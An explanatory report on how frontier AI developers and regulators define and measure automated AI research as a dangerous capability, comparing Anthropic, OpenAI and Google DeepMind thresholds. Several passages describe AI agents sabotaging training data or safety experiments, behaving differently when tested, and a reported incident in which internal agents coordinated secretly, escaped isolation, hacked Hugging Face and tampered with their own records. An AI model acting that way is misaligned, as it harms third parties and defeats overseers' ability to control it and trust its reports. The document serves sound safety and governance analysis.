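# Automated AI research and development as a dangerous capability: how it is defined and how it is measured

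## What is AI research, and why is automating it treated as a danger?

AI research, short for AI research and development, is the work of improving AI systems. It includes inventing training methods, writing code, collecting data, running experiments, and testing the resulting systems for ability and safety. A few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do a large and growing share, and the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, hope to automate much of the rest.

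The same companies treat the prospect as a danger. Many of them have published safety frameworks, policies that tie their models' abilities to the safeguards they promise to adopt. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies cover AI that improves AI. The feared harm is indirect. An AI system that finds a cheaper way to train a model harms nobody by doing so, but if the next system is better at the same job, progress could speed up. The other harms people worry about from AI could then arrive sooner, with fewer people overseeing the work.

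### How a model gets better

Training a language model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts text well, and then adjusting them further with examples and rewards so that it carries out tasks. Most research looks for better ways to do this, such as a different arrangement of the network, cleaner data, or a more stable procedure. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small open model called SmolLM3, shows that this work is messier than published papers suggest.

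The work starts with choosing what to try, and intuition is a poor guide. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training text. So the team first tried ideas in short training runs that used little compute, compared each with a setup that already worked, and kept only the changes that showed a benefit. Designing such a test takes skill because it has to be quick and still tell a real improvement from noise. Then somebody has to write the code and prepare the data. The main run put 11 trillion tokens (fragments of words) through the model, and the engineers had to deal with sudden jumps in the error, hardware breakdowns and a subtle bug. At one point they restarted training after a trillion tokens. Some ideas that had looked good in small tests also failed at full size, so even after testing, the team couldn't be sure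 which ideas to scale up.

AI research is a bigger gamble at a frontier company, where one training run can take three months or longer, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by academics and staff of several AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) follows a scheme by the research institute Epoch AI and divides the process into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A failure in any phase can delay all the others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work more coarsely into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (which experiments to run, what the results mean, what to try next). Anthropic's models can now carry out a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people or better, but the company still finds a large gap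 in their ability to choose goals.

AI does this work mostly through agents. An agent is a model that works in many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal, using the result of each step to choose the next. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run crashed and get a diagnosis two hours later.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model passes if its fix satisfies the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years.

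### Computing power, efficiency and effective compute

Progress in AI has two main inputs. One is computing power, or compute: the number of calculations that go into training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a better method reaches the same performance with less compute. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts data as a third input, though estimates of efficiency usually absorb improvements in data.)

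Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 500 units, and its methods are three times as efficient, so a given result takes a third of the compute it did before. The new training run is equivalent to 500 × 3 = 1,500 of the old units, a fifteenfold increase. Without any new chips, the better methods alone would have raised the developer's effective compute from 100 to 300.

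Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) takes a doubling time of 7 months for compute and 8 months for efficiency. Since 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1/3.7, effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months. If automated research cut the doubling time for efficiency to 4 months and compute kept growing at the same rate, effective compute would double about every 2.5 months. Doubling the growth rate of efficiency would therefore make effective compute grow only about one and a half times as fast.

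The efficiency figure is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that much of the gain probably comes from better data. It also notes that a single multiplier oversimplifies, because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Part of a gain in "efficiency" may therefore come from using more chips.

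Of the two inputs, software responds faster to extra research. A software improvement can be put back into use almost at once, whereas a very large data centre takes about two years to build. This is why most of the concern about automated AI research is about software.

### The feedback loop

The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. The process is now called recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI system creating a better one, which then creates a better one still.

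Some writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" more broadly than others. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it even when people still do almost all the work or when the gains soon fade. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Both statements can be true if Amodei means the broad sense, which covers any AI help that feeds back into AI development.

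Chan, Winter and colleagues break the loop into two steps. Better AI systems expand the research workforce by doing more of the tasks and doing them faster, and that workforce then produces better systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. By the paper's estimate, if AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one company's existing compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Experts disagree about whether such a loop would accelerate or fade, which depends on bottlenecks such as the compute needed for experiments.

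### From faster research to harm

If the loop does speed up progress, abilities that developers already guard against, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems, would arrive earlier. This matters because some defences speed up less than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. In cyber security, where attack and repair are both largely digital, defenders might keep up.

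Safety research could lag as well. Lermen argues that automation favours work that can be scored, because an automated researcher can try a change, check the score and try again. Alignment research, which aims to make systems reliably pursue what people intend, has few such scores. A model that misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test can score the same as one that never misbehaves.

Governments would also have less time to respond, and they are already poorly prepared. Clymer and colleagues observed in 2025 that the American and British government institutes examined models only before public release and had no way to track models used inside companies. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* described much the same gap, in which requirements that begin at public release do not cover a model already doing research for its developer. Ord adds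 that if the jumps between successive models were bigger, society would lose the chance to learn from the lesser harms of the models in between.

Automating AI research could be dangerous even without accelerating it, because people see less of how a new model came about if agents write the code, run the experiments and summarise the findings. Lermen roughly estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time get through about a hundred million words, a ratio of ten thousand to one. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the practical problem, since managers don't read everything their human colleagues type either, and reviewers can sample. But sampling works best against honest mistakes, and Clymer and colleagues are also worried about agents with aims that nobody intended. Such agents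 might slip material into training data, falsify a safety experiment or plant a bug, and so pass their faults on to the systems they help to build.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 involving roughly 1,200 internal agents that OpenAI had set to work on cyber security tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that agents inside a leading company can escape their limits. But the agents were attempting hacking tests, and the incident is not evidence that any AI system has corrupted the training of its successor.

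Automation could also leave control over AI with fewer people. A company that needs thousands of researchers has to keep them willing to do the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if far fewer were needed, a handful of people could decide to develop dangerous capabilities with little to check them. The gaps between companies, and between a company's best internal model and anything outsiders can use, could also widen. Chan, Winter and colleagues raise a similar concern about states, where a modest military lead might become decisive and rivals might be tempted to act first.

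### The benefits on offer

There are also safety arguments for automating AI research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can do safety research too, and that better systems could help secure critical infrastructure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list ways automation might make oversight easier. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept. AI could also help build better tools for checking AI, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, if their employers let them.

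There is some evidence for the claim about safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The experiment therefore fits Lermen's argument rather well, because the agents excelled at a safety problem that already had a numerical measure of success.

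Faster progress would also bring forward AI's ordinary benefits, such as new medical treatments. Specialists have not settled how to weigh these benefits and the risks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop whose participants differed widely on how likely the extreme scenarios were, but broadly agreed that they were possible and worth preparing for. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, who disagreed about timelines and about whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all. According to Lermen, 20 of the 25 still placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

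### What a capability threshold is for

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Setting a threshold lets a developer decide on its own requirements before it has a valuable new model and a competitor close behind. Clymer and colleagues describe the arrival of strong research agents as a natural deadline for having security, oversight and governance measures ready.

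OpenAI acted on a threshold of this kind in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities in the company's framework. OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total amount of that work was almost unchanged.

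Thresholds for weapons are based on a scenario in which an outsider wants to do harm and the model might help. The developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious users and protect the model from theft. Little of this applies to AI research, where harm doesn't require an attacker. The main user is the developer, so refusals and account bans are irrelevant, and the risk begins when staff start using the model, perhaps months before the public can. Protection against theft still matters, because a thief with a capable research model could build stronger ones without hiring a research team.

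Developers also want their models to be able to do AI research, whereas a company gives up little by making its model useless to someone cultivating a pathogen. OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a goal it says it has met, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company published its account of that progress the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

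Because the harm is indirect, it is hard to decide where to draw a red line. A test for weapons can measure something close to the damage, such as whether a novice with the model gets further towards a working pathogen than a novice without it. But a test of research ability measures performance on code and experiments, which are several uncertain steps away from anyone getting hurt. One researcher interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion it is supposed to warn of.

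## How do safety frameworks define the threshold?

Developers define the threshold with two main kinds of test. Under a substitution test, AI crosses the threshold if it could replace the human researchers at an acceptable cost. Under an acceleration test, it does so if it has sped up AI progress by a stated factor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use one test of each kind. OpenAI combines the two ideas at its upper level, and at its lower level the criterion is uplift, meaning how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it.

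Anthropic has reworded its threshold more than once in 2026 alone and has published its reasons, so its drafting history is the best record of what goes wrong when a company tries to define such a threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic tested for it with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) calls the original tasks placeholders and admits that it replaced them during a round of testing, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

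Version 2.0 (October 2024) turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more evaluation but no automatic safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company no longer believed that abilities at that level needed the next tier of protection. Version 2.0 also introduced the first threshold for AI research, which a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and it defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

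A company could automate its most junior research job long before AI doubled the speed of the whole field. In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy made these separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the acceleration, each with its own safeguards. At the lower threshold, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, and less about theft of the model. Once a model crossed it, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with the wrong goals and explained how it had dealt with them.

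The lower level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not reached this level, but wrote that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest new models whether or not they reached the level, so that less would depend on that judgment.

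Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The current text does not include the entry-level researcher. It instead has a threshold that a model can meet without being a good researcher. This threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are skilled enough at subterfuge to do lasting damage.

The rewrite also weakened the link between crossing a threshold and having to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since version 3.0, the company has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stops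 while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI development proceeds.

### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

In version 3.0, the acceleration test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which models improve.

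A developer might cross the threshold under the productivity reading as soon as its researchers could show that they were getting twice as much done, but still be far from it under the reading Anthropic chose. Suppose AI lets every engineer at a company finish twice as much code in a week. Experiments are still limited by the same supply of chips, and a training run still takes three months. Part of the progress between one model and the next also comes from extra computing power, which doesn't depend on how quickly anybody writes code. The staff could therefore be twice as productive while the models improve only a little faster.

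Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, however, it mentioned "some substantive changes" that were meant to match the wording to the original intent.

### The current text, clause by clause

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

In broad terms, the threshold applies to AI that could take over the work of large, first-rate research teams, or speed it up enormously, in fields where rapid advances might endanger international security or upset the balance of power. The examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it is easier to assess than the other fields, it probably suits current models best, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other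 threats. Either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold.

The **substitution** condition requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, the models could cost up to $5 billion. A model that could write every line of code and run every experiment would still fail if the company needed a few people to decide which experiments were worth running. The condition concerns what the models could do, so it can be met without anyone losing a job.

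**Acceleration.** The second condition has several parts, and all of them must hold:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, meaning the overall ability of AI models and not their score on one kind of task. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one year, so if an ordinary year multiplied effective compute by 9, the faster year would multiply it by about 81.
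- The new rate must be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
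- The trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The second baseline addresses a problem that Anthropic describes in its changelog. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might fall to half its earlier pace. If AI tools make up the loss, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the two effects might keep cancelling out and there would be no particular reason to expect a runaway loop. The company wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

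This is a reasonable answer if the danger is speed. But if the pace stayed steady, AI could be doing most of a company's research, and people could understand less and less of it, without the acceleration test being met. Anthropic would have to catch that case with the substitution test or its separate threshold for sabotage.

The parts of the test also require different amounts of certainty. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, so Anthropic does not have to settle exactly how much of the speed-up comes from AI. This makes the test easier to meet, though it is still strict because the doubling must be over the fastest sustained rate on record.

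### What happens when Anthropic crosses it

Anthropic plans to take several measures at this threshold, whatever its competitors do. It will carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems. It will examine its models' tendencies systematically, in part by studying their internal workings. It also wants its own testers to become better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. It will publish reports on all this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

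The recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at roughly the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, on purpose or by accident. By this stage AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument, so Anthropic wants reviewers to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

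Crossing the threshold can still force a delay, but only in some circumstances. The policy uses the threshold to define a "highly capable" model, and an appendix makes two promises about such models. If Anthropic has one, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or wait. Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely at present, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is less careful.

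In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new definition harder to parse but acceptable. He predicts that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the line or find a way around it. He also expects them to act on a model that was obviously dangerous but technically under the line. He thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when a pending decision depends on it. Anthropic's July revision gives some support to the worry that developers will change their thresholds, since it narrowed the definition while the company was getting close to meeting it. But Anthropic determined in November that it had met the narrower definition too.

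### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as one of three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. When a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

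OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold tests how much a model helps researchers, not whether it can replace them. OpenAI does not state how much an extra engineer would help, and the benefit would vary considerably between researchers. Such an assistant would help a lot with ten half-built experiments but do very little for someone waiting for a large training run to finish.

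Reaching High has milder consequences for self-improvement than for the other categories. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it triggers only security controls. In the weapons and cyber categories, it also triggers safeguards against misuse. This makes some sense when the main users are the company's own researchers, but it means High brings no specific protection against a research agent that works against the company.

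The Critical level describes a model that can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The leading indicator is an agent that performs as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace, for example a generation in four weeks, would have to last for several months. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

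*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three objections. First, the lagging indicator comes too late, because seven months at five times the old speed already amounts to almost three years of progress. Second, OpenAI evaluates its own models for self-improvement, the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no external evaluators. Third, nobody can measure the indicator, because OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or how many months "several" is.

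The last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because developers now release models every few weeks and it is hard to tell which releases make up a generation. The first objection is less decisive, since the leading indicator could in principle be triggered sooner, but that may not help much in practice because OpenAI gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The critique proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passed two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes such estimates. This rule would be easier to check, but it would measure how long a task one model can handle instead of how fast AI is improving.

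These levels date from OpenAI's revision of April 2025, and they may change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document goes back to 2023, and that models were beginning to reach the critical levels its writers had only imagined. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. Both events that led to the decision concerned cyber security. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in its *Path to Astra*.

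### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version (September 2025), has separate levels for acceleration and automation in machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost.

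"Any team" is ambiguous, much as Anthropic's "two years into one" was. It could mean that the model can replace whichever team is chosen, which is close to Anthropic's substitution test. It could also mean that the model can replace at least one team, and a model might meet that condition years earlier by replacing a small team that does routine work.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft at the automation level than at the acceleration level. The company already carried out safety reviews before public launches, and the September 2025 revision of its framework extended them to large internal deployments. This matters for automated AI R&D because the risk begins with internal use.

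| Developer and test | What the developer looks for | Factor | Baseline | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers | Full replacement | Its own research staff | Within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Faster progress in aggregate capabilities, observed or expected, plausibly due to automation | 2× | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI contributions | None |
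| OpenAI, High | Impact on its researchers' work | One mid-career research engineer for each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A research-scientist agent | Superhuman | Human research scientists | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Time taken for a generation of model improvement | 5×, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | None |
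| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Faster AI progress through use of the model | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model able to do the work of any Google team improving AI | Full replacement | The human team | Roughly comparable total cost |

The 2× and the 5× in the table measure different things. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the past rate, when AI helped little, and with the rate that would have been expected without much AI help. OpenAI compares how long a generation takes with how long it took in a single past year, when its researchers already had some help from AI. A company could also shorten the time between generations by making each one a smaller improvement, which would not raise the rate of progress as Anthropic defines it.

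### What the law requires

Company frameworks like these served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. The regulations include little of the frameworks' wording on AI research.

The most explicit text is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. It includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development" in a list of model capabilities to consider when identifying serious risks. It also has a risk category called loss of control, which covers models that autonomously create or improve other AI models. But the code sets no level at which the capability becomes unacceptable, and developers define their own risk tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and California's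 law. The framework has tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

California's SB 53 does not name automated AI research. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research alone does not meet this definition. The law covers the subject indirectly, by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in a separate compliance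 document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to test whether a model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then made the act similar to California's, and neither law has a threshold for automated AI research.

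### How the definitions differ

Some of the definitions apply only after the acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when a model "has been used" to speed up progress, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires months of results. Anthropic can also act on what it expects, and did so in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing in which the company based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that by the time a trend in test scores shows faster progress, the research that produced it is over, so a company that waits for the trend will make its safety decisions late. However, acting early leaves outsiders with less to check. They can examine a trend if they get the data, but Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in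 mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

A second difference is whether the test applies to a model or to a company. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's two levels each describe what a model can do or has done. Anthropic's acceleration test describes a trend across several models and the organisation that builds them. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner is right that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's promises about delay and outside review apply to a "highly capable" model, and the policy leaves unclear which model that is when a trend meets the threshold.

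The definitions also differ in whether they measure ability or effect. A substitution test can give warning because a model might be able to replace a research team before anyone uses it that way. An acceleration test measures an effect closer to what people fear, but it detects a change only after the company has put its models to work and the results have improved, unless the developer relies on a forecast, as Anthropic did. Two companies with identical models could therefore get different answers from an acceleration test if one had far more chips for experiments.

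How serious it is for a model to cross a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls Anthropic's an "early warning threshold". METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Those two judgements are consistent if the threshold is a warning, but they fit less well with Anthropic's own description of it as the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, when it would mostly be too late for a warning. Anthropic suggests in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none for AI research.

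## Where does ordinary software engineering end and automated AI research begin?

Programmers have automated parts of their own work since the 1950s, and for most of that time few people thought this was dangerous. A threshold for automated AI research has to distinguish today's coding agents from earlier programming tools, which is difficult because the agents continue the same automation with less instruction from people.

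### Earlier automation

A compiler translates a program from a high-level language, which people can read, into the instructions a chip carries out. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite high-level languages as automation that helped people stay in control, because developers could write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, because the programmer has already specified what the program must do and compiler bugs are rare.

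Later tools automated choices that belong more clearly to AI research. Training a network requires settings called hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. In a hyperparameter search, a researcher sets a range for each one, and a program tries many combinations and keeps the best. Neural architecture search does the same for the design of the network. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, mentions a well-known version from 2016, by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, in which one neural network proposed designs for others. A program trained each design and measured its accuracy, which was used as a reward to train the first network to make better proposals. AI was therefore designing AI a decade ago, but people had chosen the building blocks and the score, and the resulting networks could not continue the research.

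Code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot came later. They suggest the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. An engineer can give a coding agent a whole task, such as doubling the speed of a slow evaluation, and leave the steps to the agent.

People specify less at each of these steps. A compiler needs the whole program, a search needs a set of options and a way to score them, and an agent may need only a goal. There is no obvious point in this series where engineering stops and research starts.

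A threshold of "AI does the engineering" would therefore come too late to warn anyone, at least if it means that AI writes most of the code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's remark that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding. If the threshold means that AI does every engineering task without help, no company has reached it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents did much worse on another kind of engineering, failing 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

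### Where researchers drew the line in 2024

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each in 2024, when coding agents were still weak. Four of them had experience developing large language models. He asked what their work involved, which parts of it AI might take over within five years, and what they thought of two proposed tests for agents.

All eight participants expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results, but they disagreed about how far this would go. Two expected agents to implement experiments from a description in ordinary language, which could automate at least half of their work, judging by how they said they spent their hours. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected modest help with routine code, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely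 optimistic upper limit.

The researchers named reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty as obstacles. Some of these obstacles were more mundane than the terms suggest. One researcher spent much of the time on faults in large computing clusters. Research papers leave out knowledge of such faults, so models had little chance to learn it.

Eight people are far too few for a forecast, and most stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions. But the two who made the boldest predictions were closer to the truth than the rest. By June 2026, less than two years into the five-year period, Anthropic was reporting that its models could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people.

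One proposed test required an agent to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. The other required it to fix a timing error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight participants thought that AI able to do such things could automate a significant part of AI research. The other two objected that real research is more open-ended. Their objection now looks stronger, because agents can do much of this kind of work while people at the same companies still choose what to research.

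The division the interviewees described also appears outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

One of Owen's participants gave a good reason not to call the "what" research and the "how" engineering. Researchers building something new make many small decisions as they write the code, and they need to remember those decisions when a result looks wrong. If an agent writes the code, it also makes some of the research decisions, and the researcher may never learn that they were made.

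### Why the line moves

If the line were drawn at a set productivity gain, such as AI making researchers twice as productive, an assessor would have to choose a baseline. Suppose each year's tools make researchers 1.5 times as productive as the previous year's. An annual survey that asks for a comparison with last year will get the answer 1.5 every time and never record a doubling, even though after three years researchers are about 3.4 times (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) as productive as at the start. Fixing the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does with 2024, avoids this, but fewer and fewer employees remember how long tasks took with the old tools, and recent recruits never used them.

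**Jobs also combine different kinds of tasks.** One of Owen's interviewees said that most positions in AI involve both research and engineering, whatever the job title. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on code and one day deciding what to try. An agent that takes over all the coding has automated 80% of the job by hours. But Owen's participants described planning as quick and extremely important, since a poor choice of topic can waste all the work that follows. An assessor who weights tasks by importance could just as correctly put the figure at 20%.

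The list of research tasks also changes as AI takes over more of the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of a memo that summarises an experiment. Human colleagues need it, but AI systems might share their findings in other ways. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time verifying that AI designed and ran experiments properly. These changes can make a simple count of automated tasks misleading. Suppose a company has 60 research tasks and AI does 45 of them, or 75%. If ten of those 45 become unnecessary and people take on five new checking tasks, AI now does 35 out of 55, or 64%. The measured level of automation has fallen, even though people have taken back none of AI's work.

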